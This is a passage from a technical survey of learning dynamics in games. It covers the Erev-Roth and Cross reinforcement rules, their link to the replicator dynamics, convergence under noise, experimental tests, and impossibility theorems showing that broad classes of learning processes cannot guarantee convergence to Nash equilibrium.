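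Pangallo and colleagues find that discounted logit learning almost never converges in large, strongly competitive games, whereas Galla and Farmer find that learning becomes stable again as games approach zero-sum. Step size can explain at least part of the difference. Galla and Farmer set $\beta=0.01$, which is close to continuous time, while Pangallo and colleagues use $\alpha=0.18$ and the equivalent of $\beta=1$.

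In Matching Pennies, each round of this process multiplies a small deviation from equilibrium by

$$\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2+\beta^2N},\qquad N=2.$$

With $\alpha=0.18$ and $\beta=1$, the factor is about 1.6, so play spirals outwards. With the same ratio $\alpha/\beta$ but $\beta=0.01$, the factor is slightly below 1, so play converges. Fictitious play often passes the test in competitive games with many actions because the test uses averages, which converge in every zero-sum game. A low rate of convergence in these simulations therefore depends partly on the learning rule and its settings, not only on the game.

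The length of a simulation matters less for the discounted rule, because at $\alpha=0.18$ a payoff loses half its weight in under four rounds, and more when learners have long memories. Sanders and colleagues ran their simulations for up to 500,000 rounds and counted a path as chaotic if it had neither settled nor begun to repeat. But they also saw paths that looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly collapsed to a fixed point, so some paths counted as chaotic might have converged in a longer run. A path can also be wrongly counted as converged, because learners with long memories can stall far from equilibrium before moving on.

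### Turn order and the choice of games

With more than two players, the order of moves can determine whether best replies lead to an equilibrium. *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* (2021) shows that play reaches a pure equilibrium in almost no large games if players move in a fixed rotation, but in almost all large games that have one if the order is random. With two players, randomising the order changes nothing, because a player who has just given her best reply keeps the same action if she moves again. But according to *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (2025), two players with many actions reliably reach an existing pure equilibrium if they move in random order and accept any improvement, not just the best one.

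The choice of payoff distribution can matter just as much. Karelas and colleagues cite a result by Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini for two-player games in which each outcome has a fixed probability of giving both players the same payoff and otherwise gives them unrelated payoffs. However small that probability is, alternating best replies reach a pure equilibrium with high probability once the game is large enough, so the negative result for uncorrelated payoffs no longer holds.

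Random draws also leave out most of the structure of real games. A firm that raises its price by a cent usually earns almost the same profit, but in these simulations the payoffs to any two actions are unrelated. Potential games and games solvable by eliminating dominated strategies have no best-reply cycles, and such games are rare in the random sample. At $\Gamma=-0.7$ with ten actions, only 2.7% of games have no best-reply cycle.

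Pangallo and colleagues compare their approach to Robert May's work in ecology. May showed that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable, yet many real ones have lasted a long time, so ecologists asked how real ecosystems differ from random ones. Random games can serve as a similar baseline. As a first step, Pangallo and colleagues mixed random games with potential games and found that a large game can be close to a potential game and still have many best-reply cycles. When the potential game had a weight of 0.8, the average share of best-reply cycles was 5% with three actions per player but 35% with 50.

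## Learning only from the payoffs received: the Erev-Roth model

Most of the learners described so far know what each of their actions would have earned. But someone who tries one route to work learns only how long that route took. The best-known learning rule for players who see only the payoffs they receive comes from Roth and Erev's *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (1995), which uses it to explain behaviour in experiments.

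Every action starts with a positive score. After each round, the player adds the payoff she received to the score of the action she played and leaves her other scores alone. She then chooses each action with probability proportional to its score:

$$x_a=\frac{y_a}{\sum_b y_b}.$$

Suppose two players learn the stag hunt in this way, with payoffs of 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for hunting the stag alone. All scores start at 4. The table shows three rounds in which Row happens to choose stag, hare and stag, while Column chooses hare, hare and stag.

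| Round | Payoffs (Row, Column) | Row's scores for stag and hare | Column's scores for stag and hare | Next probability of stag (Row, Column) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 7 | 0.50, 0.36 |
| 2 | 3, 3 | 4, 7 | 4, 10 | 0.36, 0.29 |
| 3 | 4, 4 | 8, 7 | 8, 10 | 0.53, 0.44 |

Row's wasted trip in the first round leaves her scores unchanged, because she has no payoff to add. A player who also kept scores for unplayed actions would have added 3 to hare's score, the payoff it would have earned. Under the Erev-Roth rule, any positive payoff makes the action that produced it more likely, even if another action would have given a higher payoff. Payoffs must not be negative, because a negative score could not be converted into a probability.

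Roth and Erev chose the rule because it fits two regularities from psychology. People repeat choices that have turned out well, and they learn quickly at first and more slowly later. In the example, a payoff of 3 cuts Column's probability of stag from 0.50 to 0.36 in the first round. Once her scores add up to 300, the same payoff can change her probabilities by at most 0.01.

### The Cross rule

An older rule, due to Bush and Mosteller and later applied to economic behaviour by Cross, keeps no scores. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A player who chooses action $a$ and receives $u$ moves her mixed strategy a fraction $bu$ of the way towards always playing $a$:

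$$x_a\to x_a+bu\,(1-x_a),\qquad x_c\to x_c-bu\,x_c\quad\text{for every other action } c.$$

With all payoffs in the same three rounds divided by 4 and a step size of $b=0.2$, Column's probability of stag goes from 0.50 to 0.43, then 0.36, then back up to 0.49. A given payoff moves a given strategy by the same amount in round 1 and in round 1,000, so learning does not slow down with experience.

The two rules are closely related. If the Erev-Roth player's scores add up to $S$ and she earns $u$ from action $a$, her new probability of $a$ is

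$$\frac{y_a+u}{S+u}=x_a+\frac{u}{S+u}\,(1-x_a).$$

This is the Cross rule with step size $1/(S+u)$, which shrinks as payoffs accumulate.

### Two routes to the replicator dynamics

Börgers and Sarin showed in 1997, in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, that the Cross rule leads to the replicator dynamics when the steps are small. With probability $x_a$ the player chooses $a$ and its probability rises by $b\,v_a(1-x_a)$ on average. With probability $x_c$ she chooses some other action $c$, and the probability of $a$ falls by $b\,v_c\,x_a$. The expected change is therefore

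$$x_a\,b\,v_a(1-x_a)-\sum_{c\ne a}x_c\,b\,v_c\,x_a=b\,x_a\Big[v_a-\sum_c x_c v_c\Big].$$

Apart from the step size, the right-hand side is the replicator equation that logit learning also produces. Here the factor $x_a$ arises because a player who rarely plays an action rarely reinforces it.

For the Erev-Roth rule, the same calculation gives an expected change of

$$\frac{1}{S}\,x_a\Big[v_a-\sum_c x_c v_c\Big]$$

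plus terms of order $1/S^2$. Each player's total $S$ grows at the rate of her own average payoff, so players who earn more take smaller steps. Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, relate the rule to the adjusted replicator dynamics of Maynard Smith, which divide each player's equation by her average payoff:

$$\dot x_a=x_a\,\frac{v_a-\sum_c x_c v_c}{\sum_c x_c v_c}.$$

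Both equations have the same rest points, but adding a constant to all payoffs affects only the adjusted version. Suppose a player has an action U that always pays 2 and an action D that always pays 1. Once she mostly plays U, her total score after $n$ rounds is about $2n$, and D's score grows at an average relative rate of $1/(2n)$. D's score therefore grows like $\sqrt n$, and the probability of D falls like $1/\sqrt n$. If both payoffs were 10 higher, that probability would fall only like $n^{-1/12}$, so reducing it tenfold would take $10^{12}$ times as many rounds instead of 100 times as many. *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs* (Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth, 1999) reports experiments on how such a constant affects human learning.

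### How far the average equation can be trusted

Actual play is random, and the replicator equation describes only its average motion. Stochastic approximation theory shows when the equation also predicts the random path.

With a constant step size $b$, one unit of time in the equation corresponds to $1/b$ rounds. Over $T/b$ rounds, the average changes add up to order $T$. The random deviations partly cancel, so they add up to only about $b\sqrt{T/b}=\sqrt{bT}$ before the dynamics amplify or dampen them. For $T=10$, that is 0.1 if $b=0.001$ and 0.01 if $b=0.00001$. *Learning Equilibria in Games by Stochastic Distributed Algorithms* (Bournez and Cohen, 2018) proves that, as $b$ tends to zero, the random path converges to the solution of the equation over any fixed time $T$, for a variant of the Cross rule in which one randomly selected player updates in each round.

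The equation says much less about what happens after $T$. Consider the player with actions U and D again, with payoffs halved to 1 and ½ and even initial probabilities. The replicator equation takes her to U. But under the Cross rule, each time she plays D she multiplies the probability of U by $1-b/2$, so the probability that she *never* plays U is

$$\prod_{k=0}^{\infty}\Big[1-\tfrac12\big(1-\tfrac b2\big)^k\Big].$$

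This is 29% for $b=1$, about 0.3% for $b=0.2$, and less than $10^{-25}$ for $b=0.02$. Hopkins and Posch credit Arthur with the general result for a single decision-maker, and Börgers and Sarin with showing that a fixed step size can lead players to a pure profile that is not an equilibrium.

Steps that shrink like $1/n$ change this. After $n$ rounds, the time elapsed in the equation is about $\log n$, which still grows without bound, while the randomness after round $n$ adds up to only about $1/\sqrt n$. Play follows the equation ever more closely and can do so forever, but it moves along it very slowly. Each further unit of time multiplies the number of rounds by $e$, so ten more units take about 22,000 times as many rounds as have already passed.

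### Pure profiles that are not equilibria

If the average equation has a global attractor and the steps shrink like $1/n$, then by a standard theorem the random process converges to that attractor with probability one. Hopkins and Posch point out that this theorem does not apply even to a trivial game in which two players each earn 2 from U and 1 from D, whatever the other does. The replicator dynamics converge to (U, U) from every interior starting point, but a player who starts out playing D with probability one keeps playing it, so (U, U) is not a global attractor.

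Pemantle proved a second theorem in 1990, that random fluctuations keep a process from settling at an unstable rest point. The theorem does not hold at pure profiles, where the fluctuations disappear because players almost always do the same thing. Several earlier papers had used one of these two theorems where it did not hold. Hopkins and Posch conclude that those papers reached essentially correct results through incorrect proofs.

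Arthur's variant of the Erev-Roth rule shows that the gap is real. It rescales all scores after each round $n$ so that they add up to $Cn$ for some constant $C$. If a player keeps choosing D and earning 1, her probability of choosing U falls like $n^{-1/C}$. When $C<1$, these probabilities have a finite sum, so she may never play U again. Posch proved that play in this game can converge to a non-equilibrium profile when $C<1$, and that this cannot happen in two-by-two games if $C$ exceeds every payoff.

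Under the Erev-Roth rule itself, the probability of U falls only like $1/n$ during a run of D. The sum of $1/n$ is infinite, so the player is certain to return to U. She also cannot stay near D while trying U now and then. If she did, her total score would be about $n$, and U's score would grow at an average relative rate of $2/n$. U's score would therefore grow like $n^2$ and soon exceed the total, which is impossible.

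Hopkins and Posch turn this into a theorem for all finite games. If every score starts above zero and payoffs are bounded and stay above some positive number, the Erev-Roth process has probability zero of converging to

- a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium, or
- a Nash equilibrium that is linearly unstable under the adjusted replicator dynamics, meaning that some small deviation from it grows exponentially.

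With two players, the ordinary replicator dynamics have the same linearly unstable equilibria as the adjusted version, so the theorem can be applied using either equation. For instance, it rules out the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt, once we add a constant to make the payoffs positive. For a single decision-maker, it rules out every suboptimal action. Medical statisticians had studied the single-player case independently. They choose each patient's treatment by drawing a ball from an urn, and add a ball of the same colour if the treatment succeeds. This is the Erev-Roth rule with payoffs of 0 and 1. Durham and co-authors proved that the probability of choosing the treatment with the highest success rate tends to 1.

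Excluding bad limits does not prove that play converges. Bournez and Cohen prove convergence in potential games for their version of the Cross rule. The expected potential is linear in each player's own mixed strategy, so when only one player moves at a time, the expected change in potential equals the first-order gain, which is never negative. Simultaneous moves would add cross terms that could make the potential fall.

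### Matching Pennies: cycling or convergence

In Matching Pennies, the dynamics depend on how the two players' step sizes compare. With 2 added to every payoff, a win is worth 3 and a loss 1. In Arthur's version, both players always have step size $1/(Cn)$, and the average equation is the ordinary replicator dynamics, which move in closed loops. Posch proved in *Cycling in a stochastic learning algorithm for normal form games* (1997) that in two-by-two games whose only equilibrium is mixed, play under this rule cycles with positive probability. The cycles are extremely long because the clock is logarithmic. If $C$ is just above 3, completing even a small loop multiplies the number of rounds by $e^{2\pi C}$, or about 150 million.

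Under the Erev-Roth rule, a player who has been losing has a smaller total score and takes larger steps. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities of heads and let $w=(2x-1)(2y-1)$, so that Row earns $2+w$ on average and Column $2-w$. In the adjusted replicator dynamics, the two terms that cancelled in the original game now have different denominators:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\big[x(1-x)\,y(1-y)\big]=-\frac{2w}{2+w}+\frac{2w}{2-w}=\frac{4w^2}{4-w^2}\ \ge\ 0.$$

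Play therefore spirals inwards. Total scores respond to past payoffs as well as current ones, which weakens the pull but does not reverse it. In *On the convergence of reinforcement learning* (2005), Beggs proved that Erev-Roth learners' strategies converge to the equilibrium in two-by-two constant-sum games that have a unique one. He also showed that average payoffs converge to the equilibrium payoffs in larger two-player constant-sum games. Finally, he showed that the rule eliminates iteratively dominated strategies.

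This convergence is too slow to observe in a laboratory. Near the equilibrium the pull is tiny because it depends on the square of $w$, which is a product of two small deviations. Averaging over a loop, with the delay included, suggests that narrowing the swings in the probability of heads from 0.4–0.6 to 0.45–0.55 would take more than $10^{500}$ times as many rounds.

Hopkins compared the Erev-Roth rule with a noisy form of fictitious play in *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games* (2002). Although only fictitious play requires players to track their opponents, the average motion of both rules is a perturbed replicator equation once the Erev-Roth players experiment a little. Mixed equilibria that are locally stable under noisy fictitious play are also stable under the Erev-Roth rule with experimentation. The main difference is that players learn faster under fictitious play.

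### Ultimatums, markets and the intermediate term

Roth and Erev wanted to explain why people approach equilibrium within ten rounds in some games but show no sign of doing so in others. They were not much interested in the long-run limit. In an ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. In a market game, buyers, usually nine of them, compete to make the highest offer to one seller. Each game has an equilibrium in which one side takes nearly everything and no one relies on a threat that would be costly to carry out.

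Experiments in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States gave very different results for the two games. By the tenth round of the market game, the share of offers at the highest feasible prices ranged from almost 40% to over 70% across countries. In the ultimatum game, the most common first-round demand was half the money in every country. By the tenth round, it was still half in the United States and Slovenia and had risen only to between 55% and 60% in Japan and Israel.

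Simulated Erev-Roth learners reproduce this contrast. Accepting one unit out of ten adds only 1 to a responder's score for accepting, so she is slow to learn to accept small offers. A proposer whose demand is rejected forgoes several units and soon learns to ask for less. By the time responders would accept any offer, proposers have mostly stopped making extreme demands.

The simulations used three modified versions of the rule. One drops any action whose probability falls below 1%. Another adds experimentation, passing part of each payoff on to neighbouring actions. The third combines experimentation with forgetting at 0.1% per round, much like the discounted scores used in Matching Pennies. Forgetting keeps the total score from growing beyond about 1,000 times the average payoff, so the step size stops shrinking. The versions have different limits, some of which are not equilibria, but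 their predictions are similar until learning has almost levelled off. Even with experimentation and forgetting, simulated ultimatum play stays far from the extreme equilibrium for a very long time, in runs of up to a million rounds. Roth and Erev conclude that the intermediate term may matter more than the limit for predicting behaviour.

### Twelve games with mixed equilibria

For a broader test, Erev and Roth (*Predicting How People Play Games*, 1998) gathered every experiment they could find with at least 100 rounds of a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, and added one of their own. Sarin and Vahid (1999) describe the 12 games.

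| Experimenters | Games | Actions per player | Players | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppes and Atkinson | 4 | 2 | 20 pairs | 200 or 210 |
| Erev and Roth | 1 | 2 | 10 pairs | 500 |
| Malcolm and Lieberman | 1 | 2 | 9 pairs | 200 |
| O'Neill | 1 | 4 | 25 pairs | 105 |
| Rapoport and Boebel | 2 | 5 | 10 pairs | 120 |
| Ochs | 3 | 2 | 8 on each side, rematched | 560 or 640, chosen ten at a time |

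In the simplest version of the model, a player subtracts the lowest possible payoff from what she earns, and all her actions start with the same score, whose size is the only free parameter. Erev and Roth measured how well the model fitted the choice frequencies in successive blocks of rounds. They also predicted play in each game using parameters estimated from the others. Even the one-parameter model consistently did better than equilibrium, and adding forgetting and experimentation improved its predictions further.

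The two theories make different predictions in one of Ochs's games. Row earns 9 if both players choose A and 1 if both choose B, while Column earns 1 if they choose differently. At equilibrium, Column plays A only a tenth of the time, and Row still plays A and B equally often because her mixture has to keep Column indifferent. If both players are Erev-Roth learners who begin with even mixtures, Row initially shifts towards A, which earns her 4.5 on average compared with 0.5 for B.

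### Criticisms and a second test

Sarin and Vahid objected that the data can be explained without assuming that players choose at random in proportion to past success. In their own one-parameter model, a player keeps an estimate of what each action pays, always chooses the action with the highest estimate, and then moves that estimate part of the way towards the payoff she receives. They report that this model fits the 12 games at least as well as the Erev-Roth model and that its relative performance improves in later rounds. Their model also uses only the payoffs a player receives, so its success is not evidence that people calculate what their other actions would have earned.

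Camerer and Ho made that testable in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games* (1999), which combines reinforcement and belief-based learning in one model. The model gives unplayed actions some credit for the payoffs they would have produced, and an adjustable weight determines how much.

Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007) acknowledge in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations* that the 12 games also could not show how well equilibrium does on average, because it had done much worse in some experimenters' games than in others'. They therefore drew 40 two-by-two constant-sum games at random, keeping only games with a unique mixed equilibrium, and had fixed pairs play 500 rounds for four cents a win. They estimated the learning models' parameters from 30 games, each played by one pair, and tested the predictions on the other ten, each played by nine pairs.

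The table shows the mean squared error in predicting how often a player chose her first action. The last column gives the number of other pairs one would have to watch in the same game to predict a new pair's play equally well over all 500 rounds.

| Model | Error, first 100 rounds | Error, last 100 rounds | Error, all 500 rounds | Equivalent number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.027 | 13.6 |
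| Noisy fictitious play | 0.035 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 8.9 |
| Camerer and Ho's hybrid | 0.037 | 0.041 | 0.028 | 8.7 |
| Equilibrium | 0.075 | 0.067 | 0.057 | 0.8 |

People who played the same game differed a good deal, and this variation alone accounts for an error of 0.026 over the 500 rounds. With that error removed, the reinforcement model is off by about 4 percentage points, compared with about 18 for equilibrium. The fitted models have two to five free parameters and equilibrium has none, but the models were not fitted to the test games.

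The reinforcement model in this table averages recent payoffs and uses a logit choice rule, so its success does not directly confirm the original Erev-Roth formula. However, Erev and colleagues report similar results for the 1998 models. The small differences between the learning models fit Hopkins's finding that their average motions are alike. The players also knew the payoff probabilities and saw their opponent's action after each round, so they could learn from more than their own payoffs. Erev and colleagues note that the models differ much more when feedback is limited and some outcomes are rare.

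### Estimating what the other actions would have earned

Regularised learners need a score for every action. A player who sees only her own payoff $u$ can estimate what to add to each score by dividing $u$ by the probability of the action she played:

$$\hat v_a=\begin{cases}u/x_a & \text{if she played } a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An action's credit is nonzero with probability $x_a$, so dividing by $x_a$ makes its average exactly $v_a$. Suppose a logit learner skips this division and plays an action worth 2 with probability 0.2 and an action worth 1 with probability 0.8. Their scores would grow by 0.4 and 0.8 per round on average, and she would come to play the worse action almost all the time. The Erev-Roth rule avoids this problem because its choice probabilities are proportional to the scores, not to their exponentials.

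Dividing by small probabilities makes the estimates very noisy. Suppose a logit learner in the stag hunt faces a partner who always hunts the stag, and she hunts hare with probability 0.01. When she does, she divides her payoff of 3 by that probability and credits hare with $3/0.01=300$. At a learning rate of 0.1, this raises the log-odds of hare from −4.6 to 25.4, and from then on she hunts hare almost exclusively. At a learning rate of 0.001, it raises them by only 0.3.

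Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *The convergence rate of regularized learning in games*, describe the usual remedy, in which the player picks an action uniformly at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$. With two actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, every action has a probability of at least 0.05, so hare's credit cannot exceed 60. Exploration by the other players biases the estimates by an amount of order $\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ has to shrink over time. The noise then grows like $1/\varepsilon$, and the learning rate has to shrink accordingly.

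### Strict equilibria survive the noise

In *Survival of the strictest* (2021), the same three researchers extended the continuous-time link between stability and strict equilibria to noisy discrete rounds. The paper covers players who see only their own payoffs. A state is asymptotically stable with arbitrarily high probability if and only if it is a strict equilibrium. The probability cannot generally be one, because an unlucky run of payoff estimates can carry play away before the equilibrium actions build a lead. Once they have a lead, it grows in proportion to the sum of the learning rates, and with suitably chosen rates the accumulated noise grows more slowly.

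Giannou and colleagues also found how fast play converges when it does. With learning rates $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\dots$, the distance from a strict equilibrium after $n$ rounds is at most

$$\varphi\Big(d-c\sum_{k\le n}\gamma_k\Big)$$

for some constants $d$ and $c>0$. For logit learning $\varphi$ is the exponential function, and for projection learning it is zero for all negative arguments, so play arrives in finitely many rounds. The form of this bound is the same whether players see all payoffs or only their own. Poorer information still matters indirectly, because noisier estimates restrict the choice of learning rates. Regret behaves differently, since its best achievable rate depends heavily on what players observe.

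### Noise that never fades

Payoff observations may also contain errors that persist throughout play. *On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* adds random shocks of any size to the scores of regularised learners in continuous time. Dominated strategies still die out at roughly the same rate as without them, because a dominated strategy's score deficit grows in proportion to time, while the sum of the shocks grows roughly like the square root of time. Strict equilibria also remain stable and attract nearby play with high probability.

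With noise, a large constant learning rate speeds up convergence to a strict equilibrium, but a player who wants low regret should let the rate fall like $1/\sqrt t$. Without noise, a constant rate gives both fast convergence and low regret.

The effect of noise also depends on its source. Random shocks, such as bad weather, to the actual growth of biological populations can favour the strict equilibria of a modified game, whereas errors in a learner's observations do not.

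Mixed equilibria fare much worse. Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty*, study this in continuous games, where each player chooses from a continuum, such as a price or a quantity. In their first example, one player chooses a number $x_1$ and earns $-x_1x_2$, and the other chooses $x_2$ and earns $x_1x_2$. If both follow their payoff gradients without noise, they circle the equilibrium at (0, 0) forever, as in Matching Pennies. With independent noise of size $\sigma$ in each direction, the average squared distance from equilibrium becomes

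$$\|x(0)\|^2+2\sigma^2t.$$

It grows without limit, and the expected time until play gets closer to the equilibrium than it started is infinite.

In their second example, each player earns more the closer her own number is to zero, so the gradients pull play towards the equilibrium. Noise again prevents exact convergence, but the average squared distance from the equilibrium tends to $\sigma^2$, and in the long run play is within $2\sigma$ of it about 98% of the time. From a distance of $10\sigma$, play takes at most 16 units of time on average to come within $2\sigma$.

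Lotidis and colleagues extend both patterns to wider classes of games and to discrete rounds with a constant learning rate. Play stays concentrated near equilibrium in strongly monotone games, where for any two profiles $x$ and $x'$ the players' payoff gradients $v$ satisfy

$$\sum_i\big(v_i(x')-v_i(x)\big)\cdot(x'_i-x_i)\le-\mu\,\|x'-x\|^2$$

for some $\mu>0$. If the left-hand side is always zero, noise drives play away from an interior equilibrium on average. A vanishing learning rate can restore convergence in strongly monotone games, but at the cost of slowing learning to a crawl.

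No finite game is strongly monotone. If only one player changes her mixed strategy, the payoffs of her own actions stay the same, so the left-hand side is zero even though the profile has moved. The concentration result therefore does not apply to mixed equilibria of finite games. In finite two-player zero-sum games, the left-hand side is always zero. Lotidis and colleagues cite earlier work showing that noisy regularised learners tend to escape from interior equilibria in these games and in harmonic games.

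## Games in which broad classes of learning rules cannot reach equilibrium

In Jordan's game, fictitious play and logit learning cycle instead of settling at the only equilibrium. This might be a fault of those rules. After all, if a game has a single equilibrium $x^*$, the rule

$$\dot x=x^*-x$$

takes the players there from any starting point. But to follow it, each player has to know $x^*$, which depends on everyone's payoffs.

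### Players who know only their own payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning process uncoupled if no player's adjustment depends on the other players' payoff functions:

$$\dot x_i=F_i(x;u_i),$$

where $x$ is the current profile of mixed strategies and $u_i$ is player $i$'s own payoff function. This still allows a player to observe her opponents' exact mixed strategies and to know her whole payoff table. She need not even try to improve her payoff. The replicator and best-response dynamics are uncoupled, but the rule above is not.

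Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled process of this form is guaranteed to converge, even if every game considered has a single equilibrium. They use variants of Jordan's game, in which each of three players wants to differ from the next. Player $i$ earns $a_i$ if she shows heads and the next player shows tails, 1 if she shows tails and the next player shows heads, and nothing if they match. In Jordan's original game, $a_i=1$ for every player. Player $i$ is indifferent when the next player shows heads with probability $a_i/(1+a_i)$, so each player's equilibrium strategy depends only on the payoffs of the player who wants to differ from her.

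Suppose an uncoupled process converges to equilibrium in all these variants.

1. Raise $a_3$ from 1 to 1.22. Player 3 watches player 1, so at the new equilibrium player 1 shows heads with probability 0.55, while the others still mix evenly. Play must be at rest there.
2. Player 1's own payoffs are the same as in Jordan's game. Since her rule is uncoupled, she must also be at rest at the profile (0.55, ½, ½) in Jordan's game.
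3. The same holds for every probability close to ½. At the equilibrium of Jordan's game, therefore, $\partial F_1/\partial x_1=0$, and likewise for the other two players.
4. These derivatives are the diagonal entries of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes motion near the equilibrium. They add up to zero, and so do the matrix's eigenvalues. But exponential convergence requires every eigenvalue to have a negative real part, which is a contradiction.

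Under the replicator dynamics, for example, the eigenvalues are −½ and about ¼ ± 0.43*i*, so small deviations spiral outwards and grow about 38-fold per lap.

The proof assumes that $F$ is continuously differentiable and that convergence near the equilibrium is exponential. Slower convergence is sometimes possible. The Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics are uncoupled and converge in Matching Pennies, though only at a rate of order $1/t$. In Jordan's game they agree with the replicator dynamics to first order, so they also spiral outwards. The proof also assumes that the process is deterministic and depends on the past only through current strategies.

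Hart and Mas-Colell's other example shows that learning can also fail to reach a pure-strategy equilibrium. Two players each choose a point in a disc. Near the centre, each player's best reply is to be twice as far out as the other, in the same direction. Further out, the best reply is also rotated around the centre, which prevents a second equilibrium. The only equilibrium has both players at the centre, and it is strict. An uncoupled process that converges in all nearby games must draw each player towards her best reply when the other stands still. Hart and Mas-Colell show that this makes the centre unstable when both players move. In finite games, by contrast, regularised learning always converges to a strict equilibrium if it starts close enough.

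Players at a Nash equilibrium can tell that they should stay there from their own payoffs and the others' strategies, but the theorem shows that this knowledge is not enough to get them there. Uncoupled processes can, however, reach correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. Hart and Mas-Colell half-seriously call this a "Coordination Conservation Law", meaning that if the equilibrium concept involves no coordination, the learning process has to supply it.

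### A game whose equilibria form a loop

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) drops the restriction on information and allows players to know the whole game and coordinate their moves. It requires only that the process be continuous and deterministic, depend on nothing but the current profile, and stay at any Nash equilibrium it starts from.

Milionis and colleagues base their definition of convergence on the theory of chain recurrence. A state is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return to it with the help of occasional, arbitrarily small nudges. Under the replicator dynamics, only the rest points are chain recurrent in the stag hunt, while every state is chain recurrent in Matching Pennies. Conley proved in 1978 that every process on a bounded, closed space has a continuous function $V$ that falls along all paths outside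 the chain recurrent set and is constant on each connected piece of it. Milionis and colleagues call a process Nash convergent if it has such a function with the set of Nash equilibria in place of the chain recurrent set.

Nash convergence requires more than every path ending at an equilibrium. Suppose play in a round disc moves straight up and slows to a halt at the edge, where all the equilibria lie. Every path ends at an equilibrium, but a path that starts just above the bottom runs to the top, and small nudges can then carry play round the edge and back to where it started. $V$ would have to fall on the way up and also take the same value all round the edge, which is impossible, so this process is not Nash convergent.

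The theorem uses a game due to Kohlberg and Mertens:

| | Column plays L | Column plays C | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays T | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row plays M | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row plays B | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

At (T, L), Row is indifferent between T and B, and every mixture of the two is an equilibrium against L. Once she plays only B, Column becomes indifferent between L and C, and so on. The equilibria form a closed hexagon:

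$$(T,L)\to(B,L)\to(B,C)\to(M,C)\to(M,R)\to(T,R)\to(T,L).$$

Milionis and colleagues use the Conley index, which records the holes in the region around an attractor, to prove that no process is Nash convergent in this game, in continuous or discrete time. For continuous time, the idea is that if a suitable $V$ existed, the profiles with very low $V$ would form a thin tube around the hexagon, and play from every starting point would enter the tube within some common time. Because the strategy space has no holes, a sheet can be stretched across the hexagon. If each point of the sheet moves as the process dictates, the rim stays in place because it consists of equilibria, and after the common time the whole sheet lies inside the tube. A continuous process cannot tear the sheet, so it still spans the hexagon. But any sheet that spans the hexagon must cross the hole in the middle of the tube, so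 $V$ cannot exist.

In this game, logit learning converges to a Nash equilibrium from every interior starting point, which is consistent with the theorem. T never earns less than M or B, and L never earns less than C or R, so the score leads of T and L never shrink. Each lead therefore converges or grows without bound, so the strategies converge too, and their limit must be a Nash equilibrium. If each player's scores start equal, the limit is (T, L), which gives both players their highest possible payoff. One reason logit learning still fails the definition is that the replicator equation is also at rest at pure profiles that are not equilibria, such as (M, L).

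### Non-degenerate games and approximate equilibria

A game can have a continuum of equilibria only if there are exact ties between payoffs. Almost all games are non-degenerate, with an odd number of isolated equilibria, and Milionis and colleagues construct a Nash-convergent process for every such game. The process moves every profile straight towards one chosen equilibrium, at a speed proportional to the players' total possible gain from best replies. This speed is zero at every equilibrium, so the other equilibria are also rest points.

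To follow this process, the players need to know the chosen equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for these problems.

The obstacle also applies to approximate equilibria. At an $\epsilon$-equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating. In the game of Kohlberg and Mertens, the $\epsilon$-equilibria form a thickened hexagon. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, its hole remains open up to at least $\epsilon=0.09$ (0.27 in the units of the table) and has closed by $\epsilon=0.12$, according to computations in Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues' *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022). The hole also remains after small changes to all 18 payoffs, so the impossibility result for approximate equilibria covers a set of games with positive measure, including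 non-degenerate ones.

This is consistent with the positive result because here play must stop at *every* $\epsilon$-equilibrium, whereas the straight-line process passes through approximate equilibria on its way to an exact one.

### Random search with a memory

Neither theorem applies to players who randomise their adjustments. Milionis and colleagues point out that a process that jumps to a uniformly random profile each round eventually comes arbitrarily close to an equilibrium. To stay there, players also need some memory. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006) shows that if a game has a pure equilibrium, uncoupled players who experiment at random and recall the last two periods can reach such an equilibrium with probability one.

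A simple rule leads players to a pure equilibrium in any game that has one. A player repeats her action if everyone played the same way in the last two rounds and her action was a best reply. Otherwise she picks an action at random. Once the players have played a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they stay there forever. From any other position, they have some fixed minimum chance of doing so within the next few rounds, so they eventually do.

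The rule can take a very long time to reach equilibrium. With ten players, two actions each and one pure equilibrium, a random profile is the equilibrium with probability 1/1,024. Hitting it twice in a row takes about a million rounds, and each additional player roughly quadruples the wait. The players also learn nothing from failed attempts, so the rule is an implausible description of behaviour. Foster and Young found an uncoupled process that is close to equilibrium most of the time, but it repeatedly moves away from equilibrium and never converges.

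### Forecasts and other internal variables

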